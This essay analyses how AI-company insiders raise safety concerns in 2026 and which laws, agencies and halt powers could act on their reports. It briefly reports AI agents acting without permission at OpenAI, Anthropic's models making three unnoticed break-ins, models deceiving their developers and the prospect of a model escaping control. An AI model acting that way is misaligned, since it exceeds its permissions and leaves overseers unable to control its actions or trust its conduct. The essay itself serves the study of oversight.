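Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and called for a lawful, verifiable way for developers to coordinate the pace of their releases. Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low, and that he was concerned about systems that future models might help to build. The company and its critics therefore agreed on much of the danger and disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic should keep developing its models in the meantime.

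David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on October 3. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He called for them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

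Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the models' abilities. His job gave him an unusually good view of how the company prepared its launches. But he blamed the company's culture rather than a broken rule, and most regulators' forms aren't designed for complaints about culture.

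On October 5, Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. The council took the unusual step of subpoenaing Turner and Kokotajlo. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed an NDA, because NDAs usually allow legally compelled disclosures. Kokotajlo had also testified to a US Senate subcommittee five days earlier. He said there that he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

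### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Three days after the council hearing, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who chairs the International AI Safety Report, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon made a milder appeal. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

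People who leave an AI company are free to speak and deprive it of their labour, but they lose their access to inside information. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he relies on disclosures and outside contacts for much of what he says about its 2026 models. He told the senators that OpenAI had had several incidents in which groups of AI agents acted without permission, and that METR had been able to investigate only one of them, with six days on the premises. Someone still working on those systems could have told the senators much more, but would probably have suffered more for it.

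If everyone who worries about safety leaves, only the people least inclined to report the next alarming test result will see it. But a worried employee who stays and never speaks up doesn't alert anyone either, and her work may speed up the project she fears.

### The employees who spoke to Axios

Mills reported on November 24 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the safety of releasing their strongest models. Some of her sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

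Unlike Coxon and Robinson, these sources were describing particular models that already exist. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates are harder to dismiss than one. But readers can't tell how many had seen test results themselves and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. An official taking confidential statements could quickly find out.

Talking to a reporter is also legally riskier than talking to an official, because SB 53 doesn't protect it and a company can have good reasons to punish leaks. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It doesn't link the researchers to Robinson's departure or say whether they were trying to warn anyone, but staff with safety concerns may well have taken the news as a warning to themselves.

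### Why insiders chose publicity or resignation

The table lists the main cases alongside the laws in force at the time. The last column is a judgement about which legal channel might have helped.

| Insider | Route | Alleged a breach of law? | Legal channel that might have fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Resignation, press, open letter | No | None for a danger that broke no law |
| SEC complainants, 2024 | Regulator | Yes, in OpenAI's agreements | The one they used |
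| Balaji, 2024 | Press, after leaving | Yes, of copyright | Little use, since copyright owners mostly enforce that law |
| OpenAI executive, 2026 | Internal objection | Not publicly | Probably none, unless the launch broke another law |
| Turner, 2026 | Proposal to the chief executive, resignation, testimony | No | None obvious: SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
| Coxon, 2026 | Resignation, social media, press, testimony | No | Doubtful: he was not on a safety team and reported no specific danger |
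| Robinson, 2026 | Resignation, magazine essay | No | SB 53 for a specific danger, but not for a poor safety culture |
| Sources for the Axios report, 2026 | Press, anonymously | Unclear | SB 53, for safety staff who went to officials instead |

The absence of a broken law explains more of these choices than anything else. The "Right to Warn" signatories gave this reason themselves, and it fits Coxon's and Robinson's complaints, which were about the pace of a whole industry and the habits of a company. A whistleblower statute helps people report specific events. Even New York's broad law would be hard to apply to a claim that two companies are racing each other too fast.

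Whistleblowers also have less to expose when senior people share their concerns, because they normally reveal what their bosses are hiding. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 that called for tools to slow automated AI development. Il Sole 24 Ore lists both Coxon and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the signatories of an appeal by over a thousand researchers. Signing in such numbers also protects people in a way that no statute does, since a company can easily fire one researcher but not several hundred.

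When no rule covers a danger, legislators are the people with power to act, and publicity reaches them quickly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm in Congress within days of Coxon's post. The speaker of the New York City Council urged AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A confidential tip to an attorney general could not have had that effect. However, Congress had still not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers by early December.

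Doubt that an agency would act is another plausible reason, but the evidence for it is less direct. Bullock and Arnold described the US government's powers to gather information about AI as "almost nonexistent" in 2025. Employees may not have much more confidence in internal routes. According to The Next Web, OpenAI disbanded three teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI between May 2024 and February 2026, so the colleagues most likely to understand an employee's concern might have left or been reassigned. Some of those changes may have been ordinary reorganisation, and Turner is the only one of these insiders to have described in detail how an internal proposal failed.

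Kokotajlo had already earned his equity in OpenAI, but under the company's contract he could lose it if he didn't promise silence. A law that voids such contracts would have protected it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up equity that would have vested after six. No whistleblower law would have compensated him, because he chose to leave. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which answers the suspicion that warnings of catastrophe are marketing, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

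Very few companies train frontier models, so someone known for criticising one of them may find the others reluctant to hire her. Coxon avoided that problem by leaving the industry, and Kokotajlo now runs a research nonprofit. Hubinger and Marks criticised the state of the field and kept their jobs at Anthropic, so open criticism does not always end a career. But both are senior, and neither accused the company of hiding anything. A junior engineer couldn't safely assume the same tolerance.

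Visas could matter as much as equity for some staff. A foreign employee on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Retaliation cases take far longer, so even a certain win would come too late to meet that deadline. No insider in the table is known to have cited a visa as the reason for their choice, but the people most constrained by visas are the least likely to appear in such a table.

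### What advocates infer from these cases

Sayidali and colleagues argue that lawmakers "already have ample evidence" of how frontier AI companies can suppress reporting. The exit contracts are good evidence of this at OpenAI in 2024. The January dismissal is much weaker evidence, and Coxon and Robinson spoke freely after they resigned. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also expressed worry about their employers' approach. This shows that worry is widespread, but not that employees know about concealed dangers and are too afraid to report them.

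Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, lawyers who represent whistleblowers, go further in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). They predict that people will stay silent because few can afford to lose their livelihood, and they object that SB 53 doesn't explicitly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. Their firm would gain clients from stronger laws, but they also hear from people who decide not to come forward, and journalists seldom do. Their prediction is reasonable, though the public cases can't confirm or refute it.

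Ronickher and Rothberg also point out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect AI workers at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That route was becoming more important in autumn 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public. A company must describe its main risks to investors in a prospectus, so an employee who knew that the company had concealed an alarming test result could report a possible securities violation and perhaps earn an award. She would have nothing to report to the SEC if the prospectus honestly described the danger, even a serious one.

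### Reports the public cannot see

No published account of these cases describes a report about a dangerous model made under SB 53, through the EU's online tool or under a securities statute. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because all three routes are designed to keep a whistleblower's identity secret. The insiders of 2024 could not have used the first two, which did not exist yet.

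From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that the developers are careful, that staff don't trust the law, or that the definition of a covered employee excludes most of the people with something to report. The summary would be more useful if it also gave how many reports the office rejected because the sender was not covered, and how long it took to act on the rest.

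## Whether a report can stop a catastrophic project in time

Suppose the safety researcher in San Francisco sends her test results to California's Attorney General the day she gets them, and an official reads them that afternoon, understands them and believes her. Five of the six links in the chain have held. The last depends on what the Attorney General has the power to order and how fast the office can act.

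### What each recipient may order

A nuclear plant can't run without a licence, and the NRC can suspend it immediately if public health or safety requires. In March 1987 the agency learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant shut about a week later. The FAA can also ground aircraft immediately. In January 2024 it grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew off one of them in flight. Companies in both industries can contest these orders, but they normally have to obey them in the meantime.

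An American AI developer doesn't need a licence to train a model, so a regulator can't stop a project by revoking one. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An official who believes a whistleblower may therefore have no case to bring. The Attorney General could try suing under general laws against public nuisances or unfair business practices, but a judge would have to accept a novel argument about harm that hasn't happened.

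California also splits the information between two offices. Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not list that office as a recipient of covered employees' warnings about dangers that involve no legal violation. LawAI wants the two offices to work closely together and hire specialists. Otherwise, one office could hold a warning that only the other can interpret, much as happened with OceanGate.

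The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mostly apply to models on the EU market and may not cover one that a company uses only internally.

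US federal agencies mostly act after a false statement or an injury. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a developer that misrepresented its safeguards, and that the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime. Neither power is suited to stopping an honest company that has decided to take a serious risk.

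| Recipient | Power to halt | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Can shut a reactor immediately | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful |
| FAA | Can ground aircraft immediately | An emergency affecting air safety |
| California Attorney General | Can sue, but has no clear power over a lawful project | Normally a breach of law |
| California Office of Emergency Services | None that is clear | Not applicable |
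| EU AI Office | Can request a restriction or recall, backed by fines | A breach of the AI Act or a serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| US Commerce Department | Can restrict foreign access through export controls | A national security concern that export law covers |
| FTC and SEC | Can penalise deception and seek court orders against it | A misleading statement or practice |

### The order that took two models offline

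In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that the US government can act against an AI model within days of its release. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on June 9, and Amazon researchers used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. On June 12 the department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the model underneath it. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

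The probable legal basis is export law, which lets the department send a company a letter imposing a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats it as unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export.

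The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company also said the letter gave no specific details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier notice of a national security threat.

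Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review. The models had been under the controls for 18 days. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require such a review.

The episode is only mildly encouraging for whistleblowers. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, and Amazon's researchers had used a model that was already public. An engineer with the same finding would have had less influence in Washington. The order also concerned foreign nationals, so it would not have stopped American staff from using the models internally or training new ones. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models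 from other companies, and that the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. A power that depends this much on politics could fail to stop a worse project at a company the government favors.

### One report against the calendar

An AI project can move quickly. DeepSeek said that the main training run for its V3 model in 2024 took less than two months, and OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.5 widely before outside testers had finished. The timeline below uses invented dates for the company. On day 0, a researcher reports both to the Attorney General and through the company's internal channel. The later rows use deadlines and average durations from other systems to show how long similar steps take.

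| Day | At the company | In the reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests show that the model is dangerous | The researcher reports; SB 53 sets the Attorney General no deadline to respond |
| 7 | Managers discuss the results | An EU member state's authority would have to acknowledge a report |
| 14 | Staff start using the model for research | No further step due |
| 30 | The model helps to train its successor | The company owes her its first monthly update |
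| 45 | The company releases the model | No further step due |
| 70 | The successor finishes training | No further step due |
| 91 | Staff start using the successor | Directors should have had their quarterly report; EU feedback would be due |
| 270 | A third model is in use | An average OSHA retaliation investigation would end |
| 730 | The first model is obsolete | The SEC would file charges in an average case |

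The EU deadline is three months, or six in justified cases, and an authority can meet it by telling the whistleblower what it plans to do, even if it hasn't acted yet. The last row uses the SEC's own figure for fiscal 2019, when the agency took about two years on average to go from opening an investigation to filing a case.

The quarterly report to directors could arrive sooner, depending on when in the quarter the researcher speaks up. If she is equally likely to report on any of the 91 days, the chance that the directors hear before internal use begins is 14 in 91, or about 15 percent. The chance that they hear before the release is about 49 percent. A rule that sent any allegation of catastrophic risk to independent directors within 48 hours would avoid this delay at almost no cost.

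How quickly a warning moves through a government depends partly on how the reporting system is designed. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to top officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that CRITIC cut the average delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year, and proposes a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities. Such a system would help only if the people receiving the warnings had the power to act on them.

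### When experts disagree about the danger

Peach Bottom was an easy case because everyone agrees that reactor operators should be awake. The researcher's report would start an argument. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster costing $100 billion at 5 percent, and an equally qualified colleague puts it at 0.05 percent. A 45-day pause would cost the company $300 million and let it remove half the risk. The pause is worth its cost if

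*p × 0.5 × $100 billion > $300 million*

which is true when *p*, the chance of disaster, is above 0.6 percent. An official who gives both experts equal weight gets an average of about 2.5 percent and should order the pause, although one of the experts thinks it a waste of money.

Statutes seldom let an official reason this way. They require a danger to be "substantial and specific" or "imminent", and neither term gives a judge a probability to compare with 2.5 percent. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would protect the researcher even if most experts thought the danger remote. It wouldn't determine when the government may stop the work. That decision probably needs a stricter test, because a mistaken halt harms more people than a mistaken report does.

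### Small teams and hazardous details

If only six people understand a secret project, an employer who learns that one of them reported it has a one-in-six chance of guessing who. LawAI thinks companies can probably identify people who use SB 53's anonymous channel, and notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. Reporting to the Attorney General's office may be no safer, since the law doesn't require the office to provide confidentiality or anonymity.

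The contents of a report can also be dangerous. If the researcher attaches a conversation in which the model explains how to grow a pathogen, she has put that explanation on a government computer, and an office that collected many such files would attract spies. She could instead report only the kind of danger, the name of the test and the location of the record, and an official with a security clearance could then read the full record at the company. But leaving the record there gives a dishonest company time to alter it, so the agency would need the power to arrive unannounced and order the company to preserve its logs.

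### Secret projects run by governments

Whistleblower protection is least certain when a government runs the project. SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both exclude risks from lawful federal activity. Hastings-Woodhouse, discussing a possible government project to build human-level AI, notes that a 2013 law protects federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger. But that law doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, which might well run such a project.

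Staff at intelligence agencies have a separate route to Congress. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent concern is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Three weeks is fast compared with the timeline above. But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence missed the seven-day deadline for a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the committees received it more than three weeks late. The definition of an urgent concern also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and officials could describe a dispute over AI risk that way.

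Some agencies have formal channels for technical disagreement. At the NRC, a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection, ideally with members from outside that person's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for an AI project, with a surrogate to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. Such a process would also suit private developers, since most of them offer no appeal. But the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, considers it untested whether statutes protect employees who use these channels.

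Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, as workers on Toyota's production lines can stop the line by pulling a cord. The employee would have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to letting the person who sees the danger stop it. An employee could use this power for sabotage, but a false alarm that lasts an hour would waste very little compared with the cost of the run. If the run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, the loss is about $200,000.

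### Repairs that protect the whistleblower

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose several amendments to it, including a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. The maximum is about three and a half days' revenue, so it would hurt the company without ruining it, and it would cost the state little to impose. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue on which to base a fine. The FRONTIER Act uses spending on AI development as well as revenue to decide which companies are large, and a fine could be based on whichever is larger.

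A second amendment would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. This would help most when an employee can't show that her manager knew about the report. Employers object that somebody who expects to lose her job could file a false report to protect herself, as most unproductive employees with protection did in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment. The reasonable-belief standard would exclude the worst of these cases, but companies would still have to spend time and pay legal fees to disprove the rest. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days to punish the employee.

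A federal rule could extend SB 53's early injunctions to other states, so that a judge could restore a whistleblower's job before trial. This could be especially valuable to a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job. Gitau and colleagues propose a separate ban on retaliation through immigration status. The company may reasonably fear restoring access to secret systems for someone it suspects of leaking. A judge could order it to keep paying the employee without restoring that access, but such an order would cost the company a salary and have no effect on the project.

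Gitau and colleagues would also let outside evaluators, once the act covered them, go straight to court when a complaint to the Labor Department would not suit them. Covering evaluators might lead developers to invite fewer of them, since nothing obliges developers to invite any. Retaliation would also be hard to prove, because a developer can give many innocent reasons for not inviting an evaluator back. The protection would work better if the law required developers to grant access. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give a licensed verifier unredacted records at any time.

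The most contentious amendment would protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU's Whistleblower Directive already protects public disclosure in similar circumstances. A newspaper story can create pressure within a day, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed, but no one can take back a published method for making a weapon. A sensible compromise would protect people who reveal that a danger exists and that officials have not acted, provided they leave out technical instructions. Companies could still lose legitimate secrets if an employee misjudged what was safe to publish.

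### A specialist office

Beri and Baker want governments to set up an AI whistleblower office with enough staff to process its tips. If the office received 500 reports a year and each took an expert three days, it would need about seven experts to do the 1,500 days of work. At $500,000 each, which might compete with what AI companies pay, they would cost about $3.5 million a year.

Finding seven suitable people would be harder than paying them. Most would come from the companies they had to assess, and some would hope to return. Placing the office in an agency that also promotes the AI industry would create another conflict of interest. If the office could only read reports, the researcher would again have an official who believed her but could do nothing. The office would need the right to demand records and direct access to someone who could order a halt.

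### Power to pause a project

Several proposals would create that power, but none was law as of early December 2026. The table shows how they differ, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised.

| Proposal | Who could stop the work | On what grounds | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one for a provisional order | Development, deployment and internal use |
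| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Shutdown of a model or limits on it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | An unacceptable danger | Release, with tests before internal use too |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by refusing a licence | No approval | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk of a specified catastrophe | Release or use |

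The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, while the Kill Switch Act would set the maximum at $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

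The FRONTIER Act would give an independent verifier 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary describes no such route for an employee's warning. Adding one would be easy, and it could get the researcher's report to the person able to stop the project well before day 14 in the timeline.

Emergency powers can be abused. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but says the process must be transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", and it thought the June order fell short of this. Its own draft bill would require the department to persuade a court before blocking a release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports critics' objection that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The FRONTIER Act provides for a short halt followed by a hearing,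 which seems better for a danger that could be irreversible. A mistaken 45-day order would still cost a company about an eighth of a year's revenue from the halted model.

The trigger for a shutdown is another weakness. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it and whether anyone had rehearsed it. A requirement that the risk be "imminent" could exclude the warnings that leave the most time to act. If the researcher thinks a model may escape control after two more rounds of training, the company could argue that the danger isn't imminent yet.

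Passing any of these bills will be difficult. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) expects that AI legislation will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Yet the same administration has taken considerable control over releases, which the Center for American Progress calls "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. A statute with deadlines and hearings might appeal even to companies that would rather have no licensing.

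### What companies fear

A company's trade secrets are often worth more than any fine, and a regulator's staff may later work for a competitor. These risks are a good reason to limit who receives technical data and to punish officials who leak it, but a weaker reason to keep the data from regulators altogether, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already show governments their most valuable designs.

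False alarms are a more serious worry. Anthropic said that applying the government's June standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No safeguard in the industry stops every jailbreak, so a rule that treated each jailbreak as an emergency would be unworkable. Regulators might also order too many halts, because they would get most of the blame for a missed disaster while companies would bear most of the cost of mistaken orders. Short-lived orders and quick hearings limit the damage, as would compensation for halts that a court found baseless.

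Employers also say that staff will discuss risks less openly if any message might reach an agency. An engineer might make a phone call instead of writing a memo, leaving the next investigator without a record. Managers' trust dropped in Wallmeier and Promann's game, which gives the employers' argument a little support.

NASA runs a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines, and the FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses from people who would never file a formal complaint. But it would be the wrong place to report executives who had knowingly accepted a danger, because its staff would have no power to stop them.

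### Checks that need no volunteer

A duty to report incidents works even if every employee is afraid to speak. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents it covers involve harm that has already happened, with the main exception being a model that deceives its developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act's definition of an incident would not require actual harm, though it leaves out deception. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would go further and require large developers to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

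A company can report only the incidents it notices. Anthropic, for example, overlooked three break-ins by its own models until a competitor's disclosure prompted a search. The company also decides whether an event meets the definition of a reportable incident. Whistleblowers can still help by reporting that the company missed a reporting deadline.

Audits look for problems the company hasn't recognised or would rather not mention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warns that without a licensing system, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An annual audit could also miss a model that a company trained, used and replaced between visits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report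 on implementing SB 53, says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A bill from Rep. Whitesides's office would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on how much AI contributes to developing new models. Those figures could reveal a fast internal project that no audit was due to examine.

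Resident inspectors come closest to replacing voluntary whistleblowers. The NRC bases inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, usually at least two, and limits how long each can stay so that they don't get too close to the staff. The SAFE AI Act would similarly embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Like random inspections, an inspector's daily awkward questions also help hide which inquiries were prompted by a whistleblower.

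But Peach Bottom had resident inspectors too, and operators there still slept on duty for months before the NRC received the information that led it to act. An inspector can't watch every night shift, and an evaluator inside an AI company couldn't read every test log or attend every meeting. The SAFE AI Act would introduce emergency halting orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would wait 18 months. In the timeline above, the company had a third model in use after nine months.
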